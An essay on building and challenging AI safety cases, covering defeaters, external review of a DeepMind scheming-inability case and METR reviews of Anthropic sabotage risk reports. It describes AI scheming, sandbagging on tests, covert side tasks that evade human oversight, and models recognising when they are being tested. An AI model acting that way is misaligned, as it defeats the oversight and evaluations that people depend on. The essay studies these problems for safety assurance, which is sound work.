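# Conflicting Evidence and Open Doubts in Combined AI Safety Arguments

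## Safety cases, doubts and an example of conflicting evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator or another evaluator decides whether to accept it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They have since spread to aerospace, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and more recently to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build such models, have included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research agenda in 2024.

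A safety case consists of claims, evidence and steps of reasoning. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and the top claim is the overall conclusion. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) give a minimal example, in which the top claim is that a system is safe. Two lower claims support it, one that hazard A is gone and one that hazard B is gone. Test results or similar evidence support each of these lower claims. The argument can be read from the top down with "because" between the levels.

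Every "because" relies on a rule that people often leave unstated. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this rule the warrant in 1958. In the example argument, the rule is roughly that a system without hazards is safe, which applies only if A and B were the only hazards. A reader who carefully checks the test results but ignores the rule may accept a bad argument.

This happens in AI safety cases too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a published template for a case about cyber misuse. Its top claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support this. The first is that the system, even without safeguards, would not make attackers who use conventional methods more effective. The second is that it poses no risk of novel kinds of attack. Feakins and colleagues point out that the second claim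 rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence would establish it.

Feakins and colleagues' larger complaint is that AI researchers tend to treat a safety case as a justification for release once the model exists, whereas safety engineers expect work on it to begin with the design and continue until the system goes out of use. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because the test planes did not crash. This is a good argument, and it is particularly relevant to conflicting evidence, because a developer whose case consists almost entirely of final tests has little other evidence to rely on when someone else's test contradicts them.

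A good safety case used to be decent evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that hurried schedules and AI-generated documents are weakening that connection, so a safety case may be coherent even though nobody properly understands it.

### Four kinds of argument for AI systems

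In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the safety arguments that an AI developer could make into four categories, which they explain with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed, just as an infant could not steal the diamond. In a control argument, the system might be able to cause the harm, but monitoring, isolation or other measures prevent it, as jail would stop the robber. In a trustworthiness argument, the system is like a robber who is able and free to steal but does not, so the developer has to show that it behaves well across a wide range of circumstances. The fourth category, deference, is like relying on the head of a security firm who vouches that the diamond is secure. Here Clymer and colleagues have in mind a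 future in which people rely on credible AI advisers to judge whether other AI systems are safe.

An inability argument takes several steps, although it sounds like the simplest of the four. A "red team", people whose job is to think like attackers, lists ways someone could use the system to cause the harm. Testing these directly would often be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks that a system must be able to do to carry out the real plans. The developer then shows that the system fails these tasks even after extra training on them. Besides running these tests, the developer must argue that the extra training would have revealed the ability if the system had it, that the system will not acquire the ability while it is in use, and that the red team was roughly as resourceful as real attackers.

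The last of these is hard to defend. Much of what a model can do depends on the software wrapped around it (scaffolding), and Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for any given task. They suggest leaving a margin of safety, for example by showing that the model also fails much easier versions of the task. It is harder to show that a system lacks an ability than to show that it has one, because a failed test may only mean that the testers didn't bring the ability out.

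Developers combine safety arguments. Clymer and colleagues rate some arguments as able to bring the risk of catastrophe below an acceptable level only when combined with others of similar strength. Inability arguments can be strong enough alone, but they weaken as models improve. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities too. A developer whose inability argument is weakening therefore has good reason to add a control argument.

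The effect of losing one argument depends on how the arguments are joined. In the example with hazards A and B, the conclusion needs both lower claims, so losing either one leaves it unsupported. By contrast, separate arguments for the same claim, which safety engineers call legs, are each offered by the developer as support in their own right. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a model is probably safe if either it cannot copy itself and survive on the internet, or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are secure and its actions are monitored well enough. If the first condition fails, the second may still hold.

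### Defeaters and reinstatement

Failed attempts, however many, cannot prove that a model is unable to do something. An argument from them is at best defeasible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines as "rationally compelling but not deductively valid". The idea entered modern philosophy through law in the late 1940s, when Hart observed that certain conditions can undo an otherwise binding contract. The philosopher John Pollock later developed it into a general theory of reasoning.

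Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of someone who has seen a number of swans, all white, and reasonably concludes that all swans are white. On a trip to Australia, the same person sees a black swan and has to give up the belief, although every earlier observation is still correct. Pollock calls information that can force such a change a defeater. This could not happen with a deductive argument, because nobody can rationally reject its conclusion without also rejecting a premise.

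*An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, by Prakken and Horty, traces Pollock's division of defeaters into two kinds to a 1970 paper. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. If the conclusion is that all swans are white, a black swan is a rebutting defeater. So is a statement by Herbert, an ornithologist, that not all swans are white, since an expert's statement is a reason even though the expert could be mistaken. Suppose Simon, whom everyone regards as reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater because it removes the link between Herbert's saying something and its being true. It gives no reason to think that all swans *are* white, or to doubt that Herbert said what he said.

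Safety engineers also use a third kind, the undermining defeater, which is a reason to distrust the evidence itself. In the swan example, we might discover that several of the white birds were geese. Goodenough and colleagues brought the term into safety cases, crediting it to the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken. Their software example applies all three kinds to the claim that a program contains no glaring errors because the tests passed. An error in some block of code would rebut the claim. Discovering that the tests had run on an older version of the program would undermine the evidence. And if the program contained a block that nobody had identified, the conclusion would not follow even if all the tests were sound.

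Pollock and the engineers define rebuttal slightly differently. For Goodenough and colleagues (2012), a rebutting defeater is a condition under which the claim is certainly false, so the black swan would qualify but Herbert's testimony would not. Pollock counts any reason for denying the conclusion. His wider definition is more useful when the contrary evidence is only a report, which may be wrong.

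A defeater can itself be defeated. If we leave out the black swan, Herbert's word is the only thing against the white-swan conclusion. To decide what to believe, Pollock starts with the argument that nothing counts against, which is Simon's. Simon's argument stands, so Herbert's fails and the original conclusion is reasonable again. This is called reinstatement. The conclusion is only as well supported as it was before it was defeated, because Simon's remark adds no swans to the sample.

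If Simon never speaks, the observations support one conclusion and Herbert's testimony supports the opposite one. When the reasons on both sides are equally good, Pollock recommends withholding belief, since picking a side would be arbitrary. Prakken and Horty describe later versions of the theory in which arguments also have strengths, and a potential defeater succeeds only if it is at least as strong as what it opposes. Much then depends on how strength is measured, and the logic of defeat does not provide the measurements.

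Some evidence suggests that people do not reason quite like this. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) reports two studies of how people judge an argument after a second argument attacks it and a third defeats the attack. People's confidence in the original argument recovered only partly. The reason is unclear, though people may simply prefer arguments that nobody has challenged, and the finding is weak evidence of how they *ought* to reason. Still, it suggests that a safety assessor who hears a doubt and then a good reply could stay warier than Pollock's rules require. That might be sensible, since the reply can also be wrong.

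Goodenough and colleagues built a method on this vocabulary, now known as eliminative argumentation, in which confidence in a claim grows as its authors identify and remove reasons to doubt it. They accept that the list of doubts is never complete. "A safety case is always subject to revision when additional information is discovered," they write in *Eliminative Induction*. In Assurance 2.0, a related approach that Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied to the cyber-misuse template, a case's authors also search for defeaters and deal with them.

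### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer has finished a new AI model and wants to release it. The top claim of its safety case is that releasing the model does not create an unacceptable risk of cyber misuse. The developer is especially concerned about one dangerous cyber task, because a model that could complete it would really help attackers. The safety case has two legs.

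Leg one is an inability argument that the model cannot complete the task. The evidence is that the model failed in all 60 test runs.

The second leg is a control argument. The developer says that even if the model could complete the task, the safeguards around it would stop anyone from misusing it.

Before the release, an outside security firm with early access reports that, using its own tools, it got the model to complete the task once. This is a positive demonstration, an observed instance of a system doing the dangerous thing. In its first message, the firm does not say how many attempts it made or whether the safeguards were on.

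If the report is accurate, the model did the task, which rebuts leg one, the developer's claim that it cannot. But the report is testimony, like Herbert's, and the developer may have an answer to it. Perhaps a person at the firm did the difficult part by hand. If the developer can show that, the report no longer counts against leg one, which again rests on its 60 runs. If the report holds up, the model's success with different tools also suggests that the developer's tests may not have brought out everything it can do.

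Leg two, the control argument, looks safer. In Pollock's system a conclusion survives as long as at least one argument for it is undefeated, and a success obtained with the safeguards off would not directly contradict the claim that they work. But Clymer and colleagues give control arguments the same structure as inability arguments, in that a red team tries to get past the safeguards and fails. If the developer's testers did worse than an outside firm when testing for inability, they may also have missed ways past the safeguards.

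Goodenough and colleagues thought that safety cases could largely do without the interplay of argument and counter-argument, since whoever writes one starts from a single claim and gathers support for it. That simplification suits a developer working through its own list of doubts, but it works less well once an outsider presents a result.

The example raises the questions of how the firm's report affects the conclusion that the model is safe to release, and whether the release must wait until someone has resolved the matter. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, gives a reason to keep these questions separate. When the evidence for two diagnoses is tied, a doctor should believe neither, but what the doctor should do depends on how much harm the wrong treatment would cause and how much waiting would cause. When the evidence for two equally good picnic sites is tied, it is sensible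 to pick one and go.

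## Searching for evidence against the claim

A developer making an inability argument hopes its model will fail the tests, so a poor test can easily go unnoticed unless someone searches for contrary evidence. In the invented example, all 60 runs came out as the developer wanted, so it had little reason to question them.

People tend to notice evidence for what they already believe (confirmation bias), so even honest developers may stop looking for evidence against a claim too early. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) warn that this bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a safety case when developers write their own.

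Barrett, Fox and colleagues therefore want the search for defeaters to go beyond the team that wrote the case. They call for challengers inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. Anthropic did something like this in 2025 with a report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made the main argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote an internal review, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an independent one. Anthropic released all three documents.

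Internal challengers can see confidential data and get quick answers, but they share an employer, and probably many assumptions, with the authors. In the invented example, an internal challenger could have asked whether better tools would change the result of the 60 runs. The developer could then have found out before the security firm did.

### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

To try out external review, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues took a safety case that Google DeepMind had published and applied it to DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that the model could not cause severe harm even if it had bad intentions, without arguing that its intentions are good.

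In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues make this argument in two parts. They first argue that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth, the ability to get around oversight, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, meaning some grasp of what it is and where it is running, and the ability to use that knowledge. They then argue from tests that the model does not have both abilities.

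According to the theory in the first branch, a model needs both stealth and awareness to cause severe harm. If that is right, failing either the stealth tests or the awareness tests would be enough to support the safety claim. But if a model could cause severe harm without stealth, its failure on the stealth tests would prove little.

There are five stealth tests and eleven awareness tests. A typical stealth test gives the model an official task, a secret side task and some form of oversight to get past. In an awareness test, the model usually has to notice that something about its own setup is in the way. A model passes an awareness test if it succeeds in more than 20% of attempts, and a stealth test if it beats a benchmark set by the better half of the human participants. Phuong and colleagues consider the safety case valid unless a model passes at least four of the stealth tests and at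 least nine of the awareness tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two of each. The researchers concede that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, that the human samples were small, and that they took no measures against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. Later, two of them took a branch each, checked every step and then criticised each other's work.

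The search produced a list of 20 defeaters. The outside reviewers labeled ten of them as already noted by DeepMind, five about its tests and five about its comparison between AI systems and human employees. Of the ten new ones, seven concern the top claim or the theory of what severe harm requires.

The reviewers judged the case by the standard they thought right for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, and Phuong and colleagues call their argument a template. The choice of standard matters because many of the complaints are about omissions. For example, DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether "internal deployment" covered only DeepMind or all of Google, with its roughly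 185,000 employees. These gaps are serious in a case for deployment but fairly ordinary in a research paper. The objections to the theory and the tests apply whether or not DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment.

### Counter-examples to the theory

Phuong and colleagues defend the stealth requirement by comparing AI systems to employees. They say that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

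The reviewers looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without being skilled at covert behaviour. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got past the usual controls without any need for covert behaviour.

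One premise in DeepMind's case is that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage is a counter-example, and one is enough to refute the premise as worded. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. Both examples are weaker evidence against the idea behind the premise, because they were accidents and Phuong and colleagues had saboteurs in mind, who have to avoid getting caught. However, a harmful change that looks like an honest mistake may not need much concealment.

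They also read the literature that DeepMind cited. One paper supports the view that situational awareness makes deceptive AI possible, but it also discusses ways AI systems can go wrong without situational awareness. DeepMind used only the first point. Confirmation bias could easily cause an omission like this, and a reader who trusted the citation would not notice it.

### Judging the tests without numbers

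The reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. Assessors can express this comparison as a number, the likelihood ratio, but the reviewers chose not to publish any because they thought the numbers would be highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped too much to count separately. The main disagreements were in any case about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would hold in real use.

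They used five levels instead: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. Each level describes how strongly the evidence bears on a claim, but doesn't directly measure the claim's probability.

On this scale, the tests moderately confirmed the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and does not reliably show the kind of situational awareness the tests measure. They only weakly confirmed that the model lacks these abilities in the form that would matter in deployment.

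One reason for the gap is that nine of the eleven awareness tests follow the same pattern, in which the model must realise that it has to change a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. They add that a model might fail for some other reason, such as being bad at using its tools. A deployed system also has memory, instructions and tools that could supply what the model did not work out for itself.

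Phuong and colleagues have a partial answer. When they explicitly told the models about the relevant configuration mechanisms, the models succeeded far more often, so the main problem seems to have been a lack of awareness rather than poor tool use. But this finding also supports the reviewers, because if a hint is enough to make a model succeed, a model could also succeed in a deployment that happens to contain the hint.

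The two team members who did this exercise found it valuable as a discipline but said the outputs were not directly useful. That seems a little harsh, since the ratings do show the weakest step in the argument, the one from test results to deployment.

The review also came late. The paper first appeared in May 2025 and the review in April 2026, but according to the reviewers, DeepMind had limited the case to the tested model and its immediate successors within four months. Abilities can differ a lot even within one family of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18 out of 100 on a stealth test, while Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 65. A three-month review is hard to fit into a four-month window, but many of the main concerns had emerged in the reviewers' first reading. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. A short first round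 of this kind would be more useful to a developer in a hurry than a thorough report a year later.

### Counter-cases

A list of doubts can be hard to act on because it doesn't show how the doubts fit together. The reviewers therefore built three counter-cases. A counter-case is an argument structured like a safety case, but its conclusion is that a safety claim is false or unproven. The reviewers used all three to argue that DeepMind's claim is unproven, not that severe harm will happen.

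In the counter-case about evaluations, the reviewers argue that DeepMind's tests cannot establish that the model lacks the two abilities. They give six reasons and hold that any one of them is enough if it is strong. For example, a model with some situational awareness might fail on purpose, and DeepMind did nothing to rule this out. A model might also be aware of something but not act on it.

Their broadest reason concerns black-box tests, which examine what a system does without looking at how it works. Engineers typically have to show that a system that could cause severe harm has a failure probability of around one in a billion, and the reviewers say no known method can show this through black-box testing alone. They may well be right, but this reason would defeat every inability argument that rests only on behavioural tests, so it doesn't help distinguish careful testing from careless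 testing. The points about sandbagging and narrow coverage are more useful because a developer could respond to them with better tests.

The objection about human oversight is that the analogy with employees is flawed. DeepMind does not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could step in or who could shut the model down. AI systems can act faster than people and produce more than anyone can realistically check, and many copies may share the same flaw. Human overseers grow tired of alerts and come to trust automated output too much.

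The reviewers also cite a DeepMind stealth test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro steered people towards the wrong job candidate without arousing suspicion in 43% of trials. (The reviewers give a figure of 35–56%, but that range includes human saboteurs and trials in which people did become suspicious.) Phuong and colleagues think this was due less to clever strategy than to how easily people are influenced under time pressure, which would still be a concern for human oversight.

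The last counter-case is that tests of a model, however good, are not enough without some assurance about the organisation around it. The developer may update the model after testing it. The testing software may be faulty, or the model may have interfered with it. Managers under commercial pressure may relax the oversight that the safety case assumes. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about safety cases that begin only once the model exists, and neither problem would show up in a test score.

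A counter-case is easier to build than a safety case, because its authors only have to show that something remains unproven. These reviewers also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, a practice they take from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. This is a good way to offset the bias of the safety case's authors, but it can introduce the opposite bias. Knight Capital and the 35–56% figure may be small examples of this. Whoever makes the decision should check a counter-case as carefully as the safety case.

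In the invented example, the security firm's report could form the core of a counter-case. The top claim would be that the developer has not shown that the model cannot complete the dangerous task. The supporting evidence would be that the firm succeeded with different tools, and that nobody has argued that the developer's 60 runs brought out the model's full ability. This counter-case would not challenge leg two, because it doesn't address whether the safeguards work.

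### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had far better access to Anthropic than the DeepMind reviewers had to DeepMind. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted version of its report, a draft of the internal review and sample data from its tests. Anthropic also completed a checklist of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. METR then asked for more details and interviewed one employee to check the company's answers.

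One of these requests turned up contrary evidence that Anthropic had missed. Part of Anthropic's argument was that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. This is less convincing if training put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because the model may have learned to leave out whatever training penalised. Anthropic first answered that such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. Someone with only the published report could hardly have discovered this.

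An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) describes two major disagreements with the company. First, the alignment tests may be weaker evidence than they seem, because the model might recognise that it is being tested. Second, Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do autonomously, and relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals, but accepted the overall conclusion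 that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

METR grades an issue as critical only if it is likely to affect the report's key conclusion, and it found no critical issues. It also drew on its own evidence, including measurements of the model's capabilities. METR (2026) adds in its summary of the review that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR was sensible to consider this, but anyone deciding whether to release the model would not have had that evidence.

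Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues asked whether DeepMind's argument established its conclusion, whereas METR also asked whether Anthropic's conclusion was true. A weak argument can have a true conclusion, so the verdicts don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was more dangerous than Claude Opus 4.6.

A single piece of information can reduce one concern while increasing another, as METR's private correspondence with Anthropic shows. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

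Sometimes the most important objection is to something the developer left out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers another Anthropic report, objects that the company's argument overlooks a period in which AI could substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it, and that this acceleration could also be dangerous. No test result would have revealed that gap, just as none would have revealed the problem with DeepMind's stealth requirement.

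Even good access has limits. METR could not directly verify some of Anthropic's estimates of computing power. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the 2025 review before publication but made no changes. Not every report gets an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request one for the company's August 2026 risk report, but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

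An outside organisation can also assess the risk directly, without waiting for a developer's argument to criticise. METR piloted this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks of misalignment from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Language models as challengers

Four person-months is a lot of work for one round of review, and researchers have been trying to get language models to do some of the searching. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024) asked the model 22 questions about the notation of eliminative argumentation, including requests for made-up examples of defeaters. Two experts gave the answers an average score of 1.40, on a scale where 1 is totally correct and 5 is incorrect. The study was narrower than its title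 suggests, because it showed that the model could describe defeaters but left to later work whether it could find one in a real safety case.

*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) used 171 defeaters that a 2024 study had generated with AI for real cases about two systems, a car's adaptive cruise control and the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. One defeater was that the CERN case relied entirely on one monitoring system to detect dangerous losses from the particle beam, and assumed the system would always warn in time.

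Two safety experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on three points: what the flaw was, where in the case it lay, and why it mattered. They often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The lowest was for the "why" scores in the cruise control case, where the experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters.

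Both experts still thought that the reasons given for most of the defeaters were specific and reasonable. One gave the top "why" score to 55 of those 75, and the other to 50. They disagreed about which reasons fell short of that. This is a problem for a safety team with a long machine-generated list, because somebody has to decide which doubts are worth pursuing.

Rohlinger and colleagues responded by automating the scoring as well. They trained a classifier on defeaters that the two experts had scored alike, and its average F1 score was 0.84 (F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1). A consistent scorer could help with sorting, but this one was trained on the defeaters that the experts found easy to agree on. A well-written defeater may also still be false or unimportant.

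Reviewing a whole safety case is a larger job than generating doubts about parts of it. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes itself as the first attempt to automate such reviews with language models. The defeaters in Rohlinger and colleagues' study came from models now far out of date, so today's models may do considerably better.

If machines can produce hundreds of doubts, the length of a list is weak evidence of how well anyone has searched. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, surveyed 46 papers and concluded that finding and documenting defeaters is largely ad hoc. They want the record of each defeater to include how someone found it, which helps an auditor judge whether the search was systematic or just lucky. In the invented example, the record for the security firm's report would have to include how many attempts the firm made, which the firm left out of its first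 message.

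## Recording each doubt and deciding what it attacks

A list of doubts is not much use until someone works out what each doubt attacks and what would settle it. Goodenough and colleagues developed eliminative argumentation between 2012 and 2015 to help with this. In their method, a successful test adds confidence only if it eliminates a specific doubt.

*Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) traces the idea to Francis Bacon's scientific method of 1620. Bacon disliked conclusions drawn from a list of positive instances. He thought that support for a general rule grows with the number of different relevant circumstances in which the rule holds, and that a single counterexample refutes it.

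The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later made this more precise, using von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch tested whether bees would return to a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard. He also varied shape and smell, since the bees might have been following those instead of colour. In Cohen's theory, repeating a test can expose a mistake in an earlier result but can't add support, because it doesn't test the rule in a new kind of circumstance.

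By this standard, the 60 failed runs in the invented example are weaker evidence than they appear. If the developer used the same tools every time, it tested only one kind of circumstance. The security firm changed the tools and got a different result. Cohen's rule seems too strict for AI models, though, because their behaviour can vary from run to run, and repeated runs help to show how often a model succeeds.

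### The parts of an eliminative argument

Goodenough and colleagues draw their arguments as diagrams they call confidence maps. A map contains claims, evidence, inference rules (the written-out "because" steps) and defeaters, which are doubts about the other three. Rebutting defeaters attack claims, undermining defeaters attack evidence, and undercutting defeaters attack inference rules.

One example is the claim that a medical device's keypad markings are unambiguous. The claim would be in doubt if experts found ambiguities in the design or if users made errors because of the markings. A design review found no ambiguities and the usage logs show no user errors. This seems to answer both doubts, but the reviewers may have looked at an old design, and the logs may be inaccurate. Even if the evidence is valid, the review process may have been poor, or the trials may have involved too few users,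 unusual users or unusual conditions.

That makes eight doubts, but the map replaces the two general ones with the six more specific ones below them. Goodenough and colleagues treat four of the six as eliminated. The other two, that the users or the conditions were unusual, stay on the map as reasons for less than full confidence.

People can go on raising doubts forever, so anyone building a map has to stop somewhere. Graydon describes two ways of marking a stopping point in the 2015 version of the method. An inference rule is marked "OK" if it is true by definition, so that nothing could undercut it. It is marked "assumed OK" when "positing a new doubt seems unproductive", which is a judgement that a reviewer may challenge. Few steps in an AI safety case are true by definition, so almost every branch would end in "assumed OK".

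BlackBerry QNX used this method for the 2018 safety certification of its operating system, after years of preparing assurance cases (the general term for safety cases and similar arguments) in other ways. The company thought the method made the case "more honest" because engineers could question the structure of the argument as well as the evidence. The company was judging its own work, but it could compare the method with others it had used.

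### What the security firm's report attacks

The firm's report raises three doubts about leg one, the developer's argument that the model cannot complete the dangerous task. The developer should record them separately because they need different answers.

| Doubt | What it attacks | What would answer it | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do it | The claim (rebutting) | Showing that the success was not the model's own work | More failed runs by the developer |
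| The test tools were too weak | The evidence (undermining) | Repeating the runs with tools as good as the firm's and seeing the model fail | Showing that the firm made a mistake |
| Failing these tasks does not show inability | The inference (undercutting) | A good argument that attackers could not get more out of the model than the testers did | Checking that the testers recorded the failures correctly |

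Suppose the developer records the report only as a complaint about weak tools. It repeats its tests with the firm's tools, sees the model fail every time, and marks the doubt as eliminated. But nobody has explained how the model completed the task for the firm when, according to leg one, it cannot.

The developer could also make the opposite mistake of treating the report only as a rebuttal. It could then show that a person at the firm did the difficult part by hand and close the matter without asking whether its own tools were good enough, which was a reasonable question even before the firm wrote.

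Whether a doubt undermines the evidence or undercuts the inference depends on how the developer words the evidence. If the evidence is only that the model failed 60 times, it remains true even if the testers had weak tools, so a doubt about the tools undercuts the inference drawn from those failures. If the evidence is that capable testers could not get the model to do the task, the same doubt undermines the evidence itself.

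Even the method's inventors classify similar doubts differently. In the keypad example, a poor review process undercuts the inference. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) says that a code-analysis tool that misses some errors undermines the evidence, because the evidence there is a result "showing no statically detectable coding errors". The label therefore matters less than recording exactly which statement is in doubt.

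Graydon describes how David Schum, who extended Cohen's ideas to chains of reasoning, broke down a witness's testimony. The witness may not be reporting what they believe, their belief may not match what they observed, and their observations may be wrong. The developer can similarly ask whether the firm's report is honest, whether its conclusion matches the firm's logs, and whether the logs record everything that happened, including any human help.

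If the report survives this questioning, the developer has to act on it. Goodenough lists several options for evidence that contradicts a claim. Besides showing that the evidence is wrong, the developer can fix the system, restrict the claim or accept lower confidence. Accepting lower confidence may mean adding a new defeater or "uneliminating" an old one.

Restricting the claim is less useful here than in ordinary engineering. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a system that sometimes fails at low temperatures. Its makers can tell customers not to use it below freezing, and the failed test no longer matters. The AI developer could likewise claim only that the model cannot complete the task with the developer's own tools. That narrower claim may well be true, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those tools.

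Goodenough also allows an argument to stay unchanged if the contrary evidence fits a doubt already left open. That seems too lenient here. Even if the developer had already recorded that better tools might bring out the ability, the entry should now include the outside firm's report that they did.

### Counting eliminated doubts

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence in a claim as a score called a Baconian probability. If people have identified n doubts about the claim and eliminated i of them, the score is i|n, read as "i out of n". The keypad claim scores 4|6. A score of 0|6 would mean that nobody has eliminated any of the doubts yet, not that the claim is false.

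A score of 3|4 means that three of the four identified doubts have been eliminated. It is not a fraction, and it doesn't measure how likely the claim is to be true. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program made of four blocks of code, each of which could contain a glaring error, meaning one that shows up every time the block runs. A single successful test runs three of the blocks, so it eliminates three of the four doubts and raises the score from 0|4 to 3|4. When they add one undercutting doubt, which they have eliminated, and three undermining doubts, which they have not, the overall score is 4|8.

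Now suppose each block has a one in a thousand chance of having a glaring error. Before the test, the probability that the program has none is 0.999 to the fourth power, or about 0.996. After the test only one block is unchecked, so the probability is 0.999. Goodenough and colleagues prefer their score because it better shows why confidence should grow. That is fair, but the score also makes a small change look large. Someone deciding whether to use the program would want to know that it very probably had no glaring error even before the test.

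Graydon argues that the score also departs from what Cohen meant. Cohen's number was a rank. He ordered the tests for a type of hypothesis, starting with those most likely to expose a false one, and each test included all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passed the fourth test therefore had more support than one that passed only the first three. Goodenough and colleagues dropped the ordering and counted the doubts instead.

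Without the ordering, a score of 1|2 could mean that the authors have eliminated the serious doubt or the trivial one. Graydon imagines two doubts about a set of software test results. The testers may have tested the wrong version, or random memory errors may have corrupted the report while someone was typing it up. Each counts as one doubt, though hardly anyone would worry about the memory errors.

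The score also depends on how finely the authors divide their doubts. The program with four blocks has two possible paths, and the single test covers one. Its score is 1|2 if the authors count paths and 3|4 if they count blocks. Goodenough and colleagues pointed this out themselves and warned against comparing scores between arguments. Graydon adds that two analysts could reach different scores without either trying to mislead anyone.

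Another problem is that n includes only the doubts someone has thought of. A developer with a score of 3|3 has what Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence. If it stops searching for doubts, it keeps that score, but if it searches harder and finds a fourth, its score drops to 3|4 even though it now understands its system better.

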